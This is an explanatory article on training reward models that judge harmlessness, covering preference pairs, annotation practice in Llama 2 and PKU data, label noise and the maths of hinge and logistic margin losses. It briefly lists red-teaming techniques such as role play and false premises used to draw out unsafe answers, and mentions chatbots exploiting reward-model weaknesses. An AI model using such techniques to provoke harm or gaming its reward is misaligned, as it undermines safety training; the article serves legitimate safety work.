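# Training a reward model with margin ranking loss to judge harmlessness

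## What a learned judge of harmlessness is

A reward model is a language model that outputs a number instead of text. It takes a prompt and a response, and estimates how good people would find the response. A reward model trained on people's judgments of harm is a harmlessness judge. Its score estimates how harmless people would find the response, with a higher score meaning less harmful. AI developers use these judges to train chatbots, choose among a chatbot's candidate answers, and compare finished systems.

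Annotators supply the training data by comparing. They read two responses to the same prompt and mark the less harmful one, and training then adjusts the model until its scores mostly agree with their choices. The formula that measures the disagreement during training is the loss. A margin ranking loss pushes the score of the better response above the score of the worse one by a set amount, the margin. (Two formulas go by that name, a hinge and a logistic loss with the margin subtracted.)

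### From a prompt and a response to a number

Suppose a user asks how to permanently stop a neighbour's dog from barking. Response A suggests talking to the neighbour, while response B encourages hurting the dog but gives no details. Annotators choose A. The prompt, the two responses and the annotators' choice form a preference pair, in which A is the chosen response and B the rejected one.

To score A, the judge processes the prompt, including any earlier turns of the conversation, and the response as one continuous text. *Everyone Deserves a Reward* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual construction. A pretrained language model computes a list of internal numbers for each token (a word or word fragment), and a small added layer, the reward head, turns the last token's list into a single score. In *Llama 2*, the 2023 report on Meta's chat models of that year, Touvron, Martin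 and colleagues built their reward models from copies of the chat model and replaced the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a score. They wanted the judge to have all the chat model's knowledge, because a judge with less might reward made-up claims that are stated confidently.

The judge scores each response separately, and subtracting one score from the other compares the two. So although training needs pairs of responses, a trained judge can score a single response.

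### What a score gap means

Say the judge gives A 2.10 and B 0.71. The score gap, written Δ, is the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one, here 1.39. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns the gap into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(Δ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ))

Here σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. For a gap of 1.39, σ(1.39) = 1/(1 + e^(−1.39)) ≈ 1/1.25 = 0.80, so the predicted chance that an annotator prefers A is 80%.

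| Score gap Δ | Predicted preference for A |
|---|---|
| −1.39 | 20% |
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.50 | 62% |
| 1.39 | 80% |
| 2.20 | 90% |
| 4.60 | 99% |

The curve flattens at the top. Going from 90% to 99% takes a further 2.40 points of gap, more than going from 50% to 90%. The Elo system used for chess ratings predicts the winner of a game from a difference in points in the same way. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) equates one point of reward score with about 174 Elo points, so our gap of 1.39 corresponds to a lead of roughly 240.

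Adding 100 to both scores leaves the gap at 1.39 and the prediction at 80%. The formula doesn't set a zero point, so a single score, whether A's 2.10 or a −3, has no meaning by itself. Bai and colleagues call single scores "not directly meaningful" and work with differences. Oprea and Bâra (2026), in *Preference learning in shades of gray*, attribute the limitation to the data, because a model trained only on relative preferences learns to rank two options but not what makes a response good in an absolute sense. This is a problem for a harmlessness judge, because A may score well above B even when both are very harmful.

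### Where the method comes from

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, had no chatbots in mind. They wanted to train software agents on tasks for which nobody can write down a good reward formula, such as a simulated robot doing a backflip. People watched two clips of the agent, each a second or two long, and picked the better one. A reward model learned from these choices, and the agent's policy, the part of the system that decides what to do, trained on the scores. With 700 human comparisons the method nearly matched ordinary training on the true reward across a set of simulated robotics tasks. The backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time. (With chatbots, the policy is the language model whose responses the judge scores.)

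"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" used the Bradley–Terry formula with one correction that later work on language models often leaves out. People make careless mistakes even when the difference is obvious, so the paper assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random. Under that assumption, a reward gap of 1.39 gives a 77% chance that the rater prefers the higher-scoring option, instead of 80%, and no gap gives more than 95%.

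In 2022, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic collected separate sets of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. In the harmlessness task, crowdworkers tried to provoke bad answers and picked the *more* harmful of two responses, so the "chosen" response in the resulting pair is the one they did not pick. A reward model trained mainly on one of the two qualities did much worse than chance on the other. In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) count more than 500 public reward models trained on these data as of October 2026.

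In 2023, Touvron and colleagues at Meta added a margin to the loss. They trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, and asked annotators both which response they preferred and how much better it was, on a four-step scale from "significantly better" to "negligibly better" or unsure. The loss subtracts this margin from the difference between the two responses' scores, and the margin is larger when annotators rated the responses further apart. In our example, if an annotator finds A significantly better than B, the loss pushes the model to score A well above B.

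### Why compare instead of score

Training the model to predict annotators' harmlessness grades from 1 to 7 would fix the zero point and may seem simpler, but people do not share a scale. One annotator may give a 3 where another gives a 5, and according to *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017), even one person's scale can drift when they repeat the task on a different day. *Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (2020) argues that choosing the better of two dialogues is a local decision, so the annotator need not hold a standard steady across hundreds of items.

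There is decent experimental evidence that people make fewer errors when they compare two items than when they score each one. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) ran seven tasks on Amazon's crowdwork platform, with 100 people per task. Some people gave numbers and others chose between two items, and the researchers converted the numbers into comparisons so that they could measure both the same way. Direct comparison produced fewer errors and took less time in all seven tasks. The error rate for judging distances between cities was 17% with comparison and 46% with scoring, and the median time for counting spelling mistakes was 144 seconds with comparison and 525 with scoring. Unlike those tasks, rating advertising taglines and rating the relevance of search results have no right answers, so the researchers counted disagreements between people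 as errors. These two tasks look most like judging harm, and comparison had only a small advantage in them, with error rates of 29% against 31% for taglines and 22% against 27% for relevance.

A comparison also carries less information than a score, since it yields one bit while a score from 0 to 100 can take about a hundred values. Shah and colleagues conclude that comparisons are better only when their noise is low enough to make up for this. They suggest measuring the noise of both methods on a small sample before choosing one.

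The best evidence would come from running the same test on harmlessness with human annotators. The closest study here is *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), which trains tool-using AI agents to refuse harmful tasks. When the researchers replaced pairwise rewards with pointwise scores, one agent's refusal rate on harmful tasks fell from 0.87 to 0.79. A language model made the comparisons, so the result supports pairwise training signals but is weak evidence about people. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of expert ratings of paintings, provides a more indirect hint. The experts agreed more when they compared paintings than when they scored them, and the differences between criteria fit the idea that comparison helps most when the criterion is vague, as "harmful" is.

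Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, however, found that ratings and direct choices often disagree. They collected both on the same chatbot responses, asking annotators to weigh accuracy, coherence and harmlessness together, then converted the ratings into an order and checked it against the choices. For human annotators, the two disagreed in 58% of 500 comparisons. This is less alarming than it sounds, because a tie under one method and a preference under the other counts as disagreement, and because the conflicts fell mostly on pairs that people saw as close. No annotator is likely to rate dog response B above A. Still, the result means that a comparison doesn't simply record a fixed opinion, because the way annotators are asked affects their answer.

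The single choice also doesn't record the annotator's reasons. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), on medical chatbots, warns that a response can win a comparison because it is clear and confident, even though it is less safe. Telling annotators to consider only harm should reduce this problem, but I doubt it would eliminate it.

### Three uses of the score

The first use of the judge is as a reward in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The policy writes responses, the judge scores them, and training shifts the policy towards responses that score well. In our example, the chatbot would give answers like A more often. Touvron and colleagues add a penalty for drifting too far from the original policy, partly to stop the policy from getting high scores for responses that people would rate poorly.

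A judge can also be used to filter the policy's responses without changing the policy. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n responses and the user sees the one the judge scores highest. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) drew 16 responses at each turn and kept the two that scored as least harmful, because their interface showed people two at a time. They had also trained their judge on helpfulness comparisons, because a chatbot can be harmless simply by refusing everything. RLHF takes a lot of compute once, during training, whereas sampling 16 responses takes a lot of compute every time somebody asks a question.

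The third use is evaluation. Ganguli and colleagues took the lowest harmlessness score in each conversation as a measure of how badly an attacker had made the chatbot behave. Touvron and colleagues used their own reward models to track successive versions of their chatbot. Because they suspected that these models favoured their chatbot, they then used OpenAI's GPT-4 to repeat the comparison with ChatGPT. The lead shrank under GPT-4, but their latest version still won more than 60% of the time.

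A judge used to select responses only has to rank responses to the same prompt correctly. When the judge is used for evaluation, its scores are averaged over many prompts, so they need to share a common scale. The developer has to check whether they do, because the training pairs never compare responses to different prompts.

### Two other kinds of judge

A safety classifier also reads a response, but it returns a category and usually learns from safe or unsafe labels on single responses. OpenAI's moderation service, one of the evaluators in *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026), returns a flag of this kind. If a third answer to the dog question recommended shouting at the animal over the fence, a classifier might well pass both it and A as safe and leave them unranked. A harmlessness judge would give them different scores, but it has no built-in score below which a response is unacceptable.

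Ranking responses by severity and classifying them also seem to be separate skills. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) tests several models on ranking, and the only one with an explicit reward-modelling objective does much better than the others. Part of that lead may be because some of the test pairs come from the same procedure that shaped the model's training data.

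The other related tool is the prompted judge, a general-purpose language model that gets written instructions and no training on preference pairs. The instructions can specify almost any kind of answer. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) prints a prompt that tells the model to pick the more harmless of two responses and reply with only the letter A or B. A prompt in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) tells the model to give a 1 if the response refuses a harmful request or redirects it to something safer, and a 0 if it complies even partially. Other prompts call for grades, and then someone has to choose a cut-off. One judge in *What Counts as Attack Success?* grades harm from 1 to 5 and counts an attack as successful at 3 or above.

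A prompted judge's standard of harm is written in its prompt, so anyone can read it and quickly change it. A trained judge learns its standard from thousands of human choices and stores it in its weights. Ganguli and colleagues deliberately gave their annotators no definition of "harmful" and relied on their choices instead. This is useful when a concept is easier to recognise than to define, but it also means that one cannot find out what such a judge counts as harmful by reading its instructions.

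Anyone who trains a harmlessness judge with a margin, or uses one that somebody else trained, therefore needs to know what the margin does to the scores, how large it should be, and how far to trust the resulting judge.

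## Collecting and labelling the comparison pairs

A harmlessness judge learns from the comparisons its developers collect, so many of its blind spots come from decisions made before training. Llama 2 is the best-documented case. Meta gathered about 1.4 million comparisons on helpfulness and safety in 14 weekly batches, and Touvron and colleagues describe the steps in enough detail to copy most of them.

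### Prompts and responses

Ordinary questions rarely provoke harmful answers, so a judge trained on them would have few examples of harm to learn from. For the safety data, Meta therefore asked annotators to write adversarial prompts, meant to draw out unsafe behaviour. The instructions paired a topic with a technique. Topics included crime, hateful or harmful activities, and unqualified advice on medicine, money or law. Techniques included role play, false premises, misspellings, metaphors and languages other than English. For example, an annotator could disguise the question about the neighbour's barking dog by asking the chatbot to write a scene in which a character solves the same problem.

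The two responses must differ enough for someone to choose between them. Meta sampled them from two variants of its model and varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023), a project at Peking University (PKU), sampled three to six different responses per prompt at temperatures from 0.001 (almost no randomness) to 1.2. With k responses there are k(k−1)/2 possible pairs, so three responses give 3 pairs and six give 15. This is an easy way to get more comparisons, but a prompt with six responses then counts five times as much as a prompt with three, unless the developer reweights them.

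The choice of model to write the responses also matters. Dai and colleagues started with Alpaca-7B, a small open chatbot, partly because it gave both harmful and harmless answers to the same prompt. Crowdworkers labelled 53% of its answers to the evaluation prompts as harmful. A chatbot that refuses everything would produce pairs of refusals, and a reward model could learn very little about harm from them.

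### What the annotators record

Meta's annotators chose the safer response according to written guidelines. Under these guidelines, a good answer first deals with any immediate safety concern, then explains the risks, and then adds further information if possible, so a bare refusal is safe but not ideal.

Besides choosing a response, the annotators recorded how strongly they preferred it on the four-step scale, which Meta later turned into margins. They also labelled responses as safe or unsafe, regardless of what they were compared with. In Dai and colleagues' version of this label, annotators check the prompt and response together against 14 categories of harm, such as hate speech, privacy violation, self-harm and animal abuse, and mark the response safe only if it poses no risk in any of them. Response B encourages hurting the dog, so the animal abuse category alone is enough to make it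 unsafe.

Both teams screened their annotators heavily. Meta used four tests. One had 31 questions on grading and ranking answers, and candidates passed it if they agreed with Meta's team on more than 26. Dai and colleagues began with about 200 candidates and kept the 70 who matched at least 90% of the researchers' answer key. The researchers then rechecked at least a tenth of every batch and accepted the batch only if they agreed with 90% of the labels.

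This kind of screening makes the labels more consistent by selecting people who already agree with the developer. The resulting reward model therefore reflects the developer's idea of harm more than the public's. Dai and colleagues gave this problem as one reason for not requiring complete agreement.

### What a judge can learn from each kind of pair

Meta used the safety labels to sort its safety comparisons into three groups. The table gives the size of each group and how often a safety judge scored the annotator's preferred response higher on held-out pairs, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. Meta trained this judge with the logistic form of the loss and without the safety labels.

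| Chosen response | Rejected response | Share of safety data | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | 18% | 93.0% |
| Safe | Safe | 47% | 56.0% |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 35% | 59.5% |

Responses A and B belong in the top row. A judge learns the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable answers well from pairs of this kind, but fewer than a fifth of the pairs are like this, which is why the judge's overall accuracy was only 63.7%.

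One both-safe pair compares A with the answer that recommends shouting at the dog over the fence. Neither does real harm, so annotators must choose based on tone, care or usefulness, and they differ on those. A reward model can learn finer distinctions from such pairs, but also a lot of noise.

A both-unsafe pair might compare B with a response that gives detailed instructions for hurting the dog. The judge can learn from such pairs how severe different harms are, which it needs to pick the least bad answer when every candidate is bad. But only the safety label records that B is itself unacceptable.

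The judge does very well on safe-against-unsafe pairs, but training on them alone would discard 82% of the data, including all the direct evidence about how to rank two harmful answers or two harmless ones.

In a fourth possible group, the annotator prefers an unsafe response to a safe one. Meta excluded these pairs because it believed that people would also prefer the safer response. This filter is sensible because many of these choices are probably mistakes, but it may also remove reasoned disagreement, such as when an annotator rejected a "safe" response because it insulted the user.

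### Two public datasets

Most developers can't commission a million comparisons, so they will start from public data, usually Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons. Touvron and colleagues count 43,966 of these and used all of them to train Meta's safety judge. The responses are short, averaging 46 tokens compared with 234 in Meta's own data.

Anthropic gave its crowdworkers no definition of harm. They picked the more harmful of two responses and the conversation continued from it, so later turns tend to build on already harmful conversations. Anthropic also asked how strong each preference was, but used the answers only to drop the weakest preferences and treated the rest as equal. The pairs therefore have no strength ratings that could be used to set a margin, and they have no safety labels.

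The PKU data have safety labels but no strength ratings. They differ from Anthropic's mainly in that annotators ranked every pair twice, once for harmlessness and once for helpfulness. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks how to become a serial killer. Annotators ranked the full answer as more helpful and the refusal as more harmless, and the data include both rankings.

Annotators found this separation unnatural at first, and the researchers had to write a guide explaining it, but separating the rankings seems to have improved the labels. When Dai and colleagues had people give a single overall preference on the same responses, the share of labels that the researchers approved fell from at least 90% to below 80%, and the crowdworkers agreed with each other less. The comparison somewhat favours the two-ranking method, because the researchers only accepted batches that reached 90% approval.

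Anyone using these data should check which response the labels mark as the winner. In the PKU harmlessness data, the "winning" response is the *more* harmful one, because Dai and colleagues train a cost model, whose score rises with harm. A developer who treats that response as the chosen one will train a reward model that scores more harmful responses higher.

### What audits of the Anthropic data found

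A response marked "chosen" in the harmlessness data can still be bad. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, sampled 10% of the chosen conversations, about 4,200, and labelled them by hand. Only 11.8% were acceptable, meaning that the chatbot declined for safety reasons or explained what was wrong with the request. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the chatbot failed, for instance by repeating the question or answering with a string of symbols. The remaining 43.7% were harmful and were chosen only because the alternative was worse.

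The researchers labelled the conversations themselves and looked at each one only once, so the exact shares are uncertain. The harmful share is roughly consistent with Meta's data, where 35% of pairs have an unsafe chosen response. Meta's labels identify those pairs, but users of Anthropic's data have to read the pairs to find them.

*SEAL* (2024) found much less harm, rating 94% of chosen and 90% of rejected entries as harmless. Much of the gap arises because this audit covers Anthropic's whole dataset, about 73% of which consists of helpfulness comparisons. But even if every harmful chosen entry in the *SEAL* count came from the harmlessness part, such entries would make up only about 21% of the chosen entries there, half the share that Chehbouni and colleagues found. The two audits must therefore also have judged harm by different standards, which is easy to do when the data come with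 no definition.

The prompts vary as much as the answers. Chehbouni and colleagues found requests about violent crime alongside questions such as what one would write with alphabet soup. Training gives every pair equal weight, regardless of how much harm is at stake.

The failed answers seem to affect models trained on them. The researchers trained several older language models on the data with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot directly on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of the answers from a GPT-2 model trained on the full dataset, compared with 0.1% when it was trained only on the helpfulness part. Some of these were apologies for not understanding the question. Although these results are for chatbots, a reward model trained on the same pairs would plausibly learn to give confused answers high scores for harmlessness.

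### Mixing in helpfulness data

Touvron and colleagues tried different mixtures of training data for Meta's safety reward model and settled on 90% safety comparisons, including Anthropic's, and 10% helpfulness comparisons. The helpfulness comparisons were especially useful for accuracy on pairs in which both responses were safe.

This makes sense because when neither response is harmful, the annotator's choice mostly depends on quality, and helpfulness comparisons contain much more evidence about quality. The both-safe group is also the largest in Meta's data and the one where the judge is least accurate. The drawback is that the score no longer measures only harmlessness. A developer who wants to measure only harm might leave out the helpfulness data and accept near-random rankings of harmless answers, but one who plans to train a chatbot on the scores should probably keep it.

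Developers can have helpfulness and harmlessness labelled separately, as both Meta and the PKU team did, and still mix the data. If annotators combine the two qualities into one preference, nobody can separate the judgements afterwards. Separate labels let developers choose the proportions when they train the model.

Meta kept the public datasets in the mixture even after it had plenty of its own comparisons. The public data did no visible harm, and the team thought more varied data might make it harder for the chatbot to exploit weaknesses in the reward model.

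### How labels go wrong

Some labels are mistakes. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (Song, Watson and colleagues, 2026) searched for them in Anthropic's full training set of 160,800 pairs, which covers both helpfulness and harmlessness. The researchers measured the probability that a language model assigned to the human's choice in each pair, first with no example and then after seeing each of 15 similar labelled pairs, one at a time. They flagged the 8,500 pairs whose probabilities shifted most unusually. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro then compared each flagged pair with the similar pair that contradicted it most, and judged whether either label was wrong.

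Gemini marked 32% of the flagged pairs as wrong, compared with 15% of pairs picked at random. The errors included cases in which the annotator had preferred harmful instructions to a safe refusal. Anthropic's procedure may have caused some of these, because it asked crowdworkers to pick the *worse* response. A crowdworker who briefly forgot this and picked the better one would have reversed the label.

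The 15% figure is a rough estimate at best, because it depends on how strict the language model is. When Song and colleagues had models from three companies check the flagged pairs in the test set, all three gave the same verdict on only 48% of them.

Other pairs have no right answer. *Elephant in the Room* (2024), which produced a cleaned version of the Anthropic data, calls these pairs "vague" because the two responses are about equally good and even people struggle to choose between them. If annotators have to pick one anyway, the label doesn't show that they were unsure. Meta's lowest strength rating, "negligibly better" or unsure, does record that uncertainty.

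Pairs also become harder to rank as the chatbot improves. From week to week, Meta's annotators were more often choosing between two good answers, so the share of pairs they rated negligibly better or unsure rose sharply and the share rated significantly better fell. Meta still collected new comparisons from the latest model before each round of training, because a reward model trained only on an early chatbot's answers quickly becomes less accurate on a later one's.

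The PKU team had the same difficulty with prompts. After the first round, its chatbot handled most of the existing safety prompts well, so from the second round on, researchers attacked the newest model and added the prompts that still drew harmful responses. The later data are harder to label and more expensive, but closer to what the judge will score.

### What filtering and relabelling achieve

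The obvious way to deal with wrong labels is to delete or flip them. Song and colleagues tried both. They trained a chatbot with DPO on each version of the data and measured how often it ranked held-out test pairs the same way the annotators had.

| Treatment of the training data | Accuracy on the full test set |
|---|---|
| No cleaning | 68.45% |
| Delete the errors that Gemini confirmed | 68.76% |
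| Delete all flagged pairs, without Gemini | 68.79% |
| Flip reversed labels, delete pairs with two bad responses | 68.96% |

Flipping labels did best, but the gain of half a percentage point is about 44 of 8,535 test pairs, and each version had only one full training run. On the 142 test pairs whose labels Gemini had reversed, flipping gained 1.4 points (two pairs) and deleting all flagged pairs gained 3.5 points (five pairs). Repeating the last part of training with five random seeds gave firmer support for flipping, as every run with flipped labels beat every run without cleaning on these 142 pairs, by 3.6 points on average.

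One reason for the small gains is that training already overrides many bad labels. Without cleaning, the chatbot agreed with the labels on only 41% of the confirmed errors in its training data, compared with 71% of clean pairs. It had learned the opposite of most of the bad labels, presumably because similar pairs with correct labels outnumbered them. Another reason is that the cleaning was modest. Gemini confirmed 3,873 bad pairs, about 2.4% of the data, so if the 15% estimate is roughly right, most errors remained. The experiment doesn't show that label noise hardly matters, especially as it did not train a reward model or test harmlessness separately.

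Filters can also remove good data. Deleting every flagged pair removed 8,344 pairs, including 4,969 that Gemini had found nothing wrong with. A rare topic can look like an error because it has no close neighbours, so Song and colleagues exempted the 1.5% most isolated prompts from deletion. To test whether their GPT-2 model had linked identity terms with harm, Chehbouni and colleagues removed every pair whose prompt contained one of 50 such terms, including "Muslim" and "Jewish". The model then refused 23% of safe test prompts instead of 34%, but it also refused fewer unsafe ones, 49% instead of 61%. They did not propose this filter as a way to clean the data.

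*Elephant in the Room* removes empty, repetitive and vague pairs from its cleaned dataset, along with "toxic" pairs, in which even the chosen response is harmful. In one toxic pair, the chatbot tells the user to get a new mom. The argument for removing toxic pairs is that a model trained to favour such responses will pick up bad values. This is a good argument when the chatbot itself trains on the chosen responses, but it is much weaker for a harmlessness judge, which only learns that one harmful response is worse than another. The judge learns severity from these pairs, so it is better to keep them and add a safety label to each response, as Meta and the PKU team did.

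## The margin ranking loss and the training run

The model is then trained on the labeled pairs in batches, with its weights adjusted to lower the loss. Both versions of the margin ranking loss are functions of the score gap Δ. Here m is the margin and log is the natural logarithm.

Hinge form: loss = max(0, m − Δ)

Logistic form with margin: loss = −log σ(Δ − m) = log(1 + e^(m − Δ))

The hinge loss is how far the gap falls short of the margin, or zero if the gap reaches the margin. The logistic form is nearly the same, but it curves smoothly where the hinge loss has a corner. With m = 0, the logistic form is the Bradley–Terry loss, the usual loss for reward models.

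The formula a developer gets depends on the software. *MarginRankingLoss*, a function in the machine learning library PyTorch, computes the hinge. *Reward Modeling*, Hugging Face's guide to its reward model trainer, also explains how to add a margin, but the trainer follows Llama 2 and subtracts the margin inside the logistic form.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) uses a confusingly similar name, "Bradley-Terry loss with margin", for a third formula, −m · log σ(Δ), which multiplies the loss by the margin. A pair with a margin of 10 then counts ten times as much as a pair with a margin of 1, but the formula doesn't require a wider gap. Neither of the two forms above multiplies the loss by the margin, and "scaled loss" is a clearer name for this one.

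### How hard each loss pushes

The slope of the loss with respect to Δ scales a pair's effect on the model's weights. The hinge has a slope of −1 until Δ reaches m, and 0 after that. The logistic form has a slope of −σ(m − Δ), which shrinks towards 0 as the gap grows but never reaches it. A negative slope means that training widens the gap by pushing the chosen response's score up and the rejected one's down with equal force.

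The hinge loss comes from the support vector machine, a classifier from the 1990s that separates two classes with the widest possible margin. Around 2000, researchers extended the idea to ranking. A ranking support vector machine learns to score the better item in each pair, such as the more relevant of two search results, higher than the worse one by a margin. A harmlessness judge trained with the hinge loss learns to score pairs in the same way, but uses a language model to compute the scores.

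*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo et al., 2024) explains why the hinge and logistic losses are so closely related. Training a reward model is a classification problem, in which the sign of the gap between two responses' scores predicts which one people prefer. Ideally, training would minimise the number of wrong predictions, but that number changes only when a pair's predicted order flips, so it gives no gradient to follow. The hinge and logistic losses are both continuous substitutes for it.

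Suppose that partway through training, the judge gives response A to the barking dog question 1.50 and response B 0.70, so Δ = 0.8.

| | m = 0 | m = 1 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic loss | 0.37 | 0.80 | 2.31 |
| Size of logistic slope | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.90 |
| Hinge loss | 0 | 0.2 | 2.2 |
| Size of hinge slope | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With m = 0, the hinge loss has zero gradient for this pair because A already scores higher. With m = 1 and m = 3, the gradient is equally large, even though the gap falls short of the margin by 0.2 in the first case and 2.2 in the second. The slope of the logistic loss changes more gradually, from about a third of its maximum without a margin to nine tenths with m = 3.

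Without a margin, the logistic loss concentrates on difficult pairs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls this "implicit hard-example mining", because the gradient shrinks as the model becomes confident about a pair. A margin weakens this effect. Suppose the model ranks one pair wrongly, with Δ = −1, and another correctly, with Δ = 2. Without a margin, the gradient magnitudes with respect to Δ are 0.73 and 0.12, a ratio of about six to one. With m = 3, they are 0.98 and 0.73, so the gradient for the wrongly ranked pair is only about a third larger.

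With a large margin, much of the training goes to pairs that the judge already ranks correctly. This may still be worthwhile, because a wide gap between two scores makes their ranking less likely to flip when the wording of a response changes slightly. Similarly, the traditional argument for margins in classification is that they help a model generalise to new examples.

### What the judge learns when annotators disagree

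Suppose that 80% of annotators prefer A and 20% prefer B. Most datasets have only one label per pair, but if the judge sees many similar pairs whose labels conflict in these proportions, the effect is much the same. For the 20%, B is the chosen response, so the gap has the opposite sign. The average logistic loss is

0.8 · log(1 + e^(m − Δ)) + 0.2 · log(1 + e^(m + Δ))

It is lowest where the two groups of labels push equally hard in opposite directions:

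0.8 · σ(m − Δ) = 0.2 · σ(m + Δ)

With m = 0, this simplifies to e^Δ = 4, so Δ = 1.39. Under the Bradley–Terry model, this gap corresponds to an 80% preference, so the gap between the judge's scores reflects the share of people who prefer A. Tang and colleagues note that if people's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, minimising this loss recovers the true scores, apart from a constant added to all of them.

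With a margin, writing x for e^Δ turns the condition into a quadratic equation:

x² − 3e^m · x − 4 = 0

The equation's positive solution gives a reward gap of Δ ≈ 2.15 for a margin of m = 1 and Δ ≈ 4.10 for m = 3. The sigmoid converts these gaps to 90% and 98%, although 80% of annotators prefer A in both cases.

With the hinge, the gap Δ settles at m for a majority of any size, whether 51% or 99%. While Δ is between −m and m, every label pushes with the same force, so the 80% of labels for A outweigh the 20% for B and the gap grows. Once Δ passes m, only the labels for B still push, which brings the gap back down to m.

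| Annotators who prefer A | Logistic, m = 0 | Logistic, m = 1 | Logistic, m = 3 | Hinge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.73 | 2.32 | m |
| 80% | 1.39 | 2.15 | 4.10 | m |
| 95% | 2.94 | 3.90 | 5.89 | m |

With a margin, the gap therefore no longer accurately reflects how many people prefer one response. The logistic form at least keeps the gaps in the right order, but it inflates them most, proportionally, for close calls. With m = 3, the gap for a 60% majority is almost six times as large as without a margin, so the sigmoid of the gap is 91% instead of 60%. The gap for a 95% majority only doubles. This is a drawback for harmlessness data, where close calls are common, as shown by Meta's many pairs in which both responses are safe.

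If every pair had the same margin, one can undo the distortion. The odds that an annotator prefers A are

e^Δ · (e^Δ + e^m) / (1 + e^(m + Δ))

For m = 3 and Δ = 4.10, this calculation gives odds of 4 to 1, or 80% again. The calculation doesn't work when the margin varies from pair to pair with annotators' ratings, because nobody has rated the new responses that the judge will score.

The calculation for the hinge is also idealised. It assumes that training can set every gap freely and continues until the gaps settle, and neither is quite true. The labels on an 80% pair give a net push of 0.6 towards A, while those on a 60% pair give only 0.2, so in a short run the gap for the 60% pair may never reach the margin. Each response also has only one score, so training can't set the gaps independently. If A scores m above the answer that recommends shouting at the dog, and that answer scores m above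 B, then A must score 2m above B. The gaps of a real judge will therefore vary, and they may still contain some information about the size of the majority, but there is no formula for extracting it.

How much this matters depends on how the reward model is used. Best-of-n sampling uses only the order of the scores, which a fixed margin preserves in both forms, at least in theory. In RLHF the size of the gap between scores also matters, because it determines how much more reward the chatbot gets for one answer than for another.

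If all annotators prefer A, the logistic loss keeps falling as the gap grows, so no finite gap minimises it. Tang and colleagues point out that on data a model can separate perfectly, the logistic loss pushes the gaps towards infinity, while the hinge loss stops at the margin. A large reward model can memorise its training pairs, and with one label per pair, every pair looks unanimous. This is an advantage of the hinge loss, although stopping training early also limits the gaps.

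### What a margin of 1 means

In the logistic form, the margin is measured in log-odds. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward model training as "logistic regression on reward differences", and the scores in a logistic regression are log-odds. Each point of margin therefore multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7, and three points multiply them by about 20. At the rate Bai and colleagues give, subtracting a margin of m = 1 from the gap has the same effect as lowering A's rating by 174 Elo points, so A has to score 174 points above B to count as level.

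In the hinge form, the margin m has no fixed unit and mostly just sets the scale of the scores. Doubling m and every score doubles the loss, but it doesn't change the ranking or which pairs fall short of the margin. A judge with m = 1 and a judge with m = 10 may therefore differ only in scale.

This changes if something else limits how large the scores can get, such as weight decay, which pulls the model's weights towards zero, or a short run with a low learning rate. If the margin is far above the gaps the judge can reach, almost every pair stays below it, so the hinge counts their gaps equally and training maximises the average gap. With a very small margin, nearly every correctly ranked pair stops contributing to the loss at once, leaving only the misranked pairs to train on. Tracking the share of training pairs whose gap is below m is therefore more informative than looking at m alone.

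(The logistic form also ends up maximising the average gap if m is large enough, since its slope is then close to −1 for every pair.)

### The default margin is zero

PyTorch and MindSpore, another machine learning library, set the margin to 0 unless the developer changes it. The PaddlePaddle page *torch.nn.functional.margin_ranking_loss*, which compares that library's version of the loss with PyTorch's, lists a default of 0 for both.

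With the hinge, the default of m = 0 lets a useless judge reach the minimum loss. The loss becomes max(0, −Δ), which is zero when both responses have the same score, so a judge that gives every response a 5 has zero loss. A working judge that ranks any pair wrongly can also lower its loss by moving all its scores closer together, since halving the scores halves the loss.

Tang and colleagues state a general condition that rules this out. The loss must still be decreasing at a gap of zero, so that its lowest point is at a positive gap. The hinge loss meets this condition only when m is above zero. The logistic loss meets it even without a margin, since its slope at a gap of zero is −0.5.

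Each form takes only one line of code, so it is easy to write out the formula and make the margin visible:

```
gap = score_chosen - score_rejected
hinge = torch.relu(m - gap).mean()
logistic = -torch.nn.functional.logsigmoid(gap - m).mean()
```

Developers who use the built-in hinge function also have to pass it a label, which is 1 if the first score should be higher and −1 if the second should be. Swapping these labels trains the judge to score harmful responses higher, as does misreading which response is the "winning" one in the PKU data.

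### Setting up the run

A training run starts from a chat model fitted with a reward head. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) includes code for this. The head has to read the last real token of the response, because the texts in a batch differ in length and software adds padding tokens to the shorter ones. A score read from a padding token may have little to do with the response.

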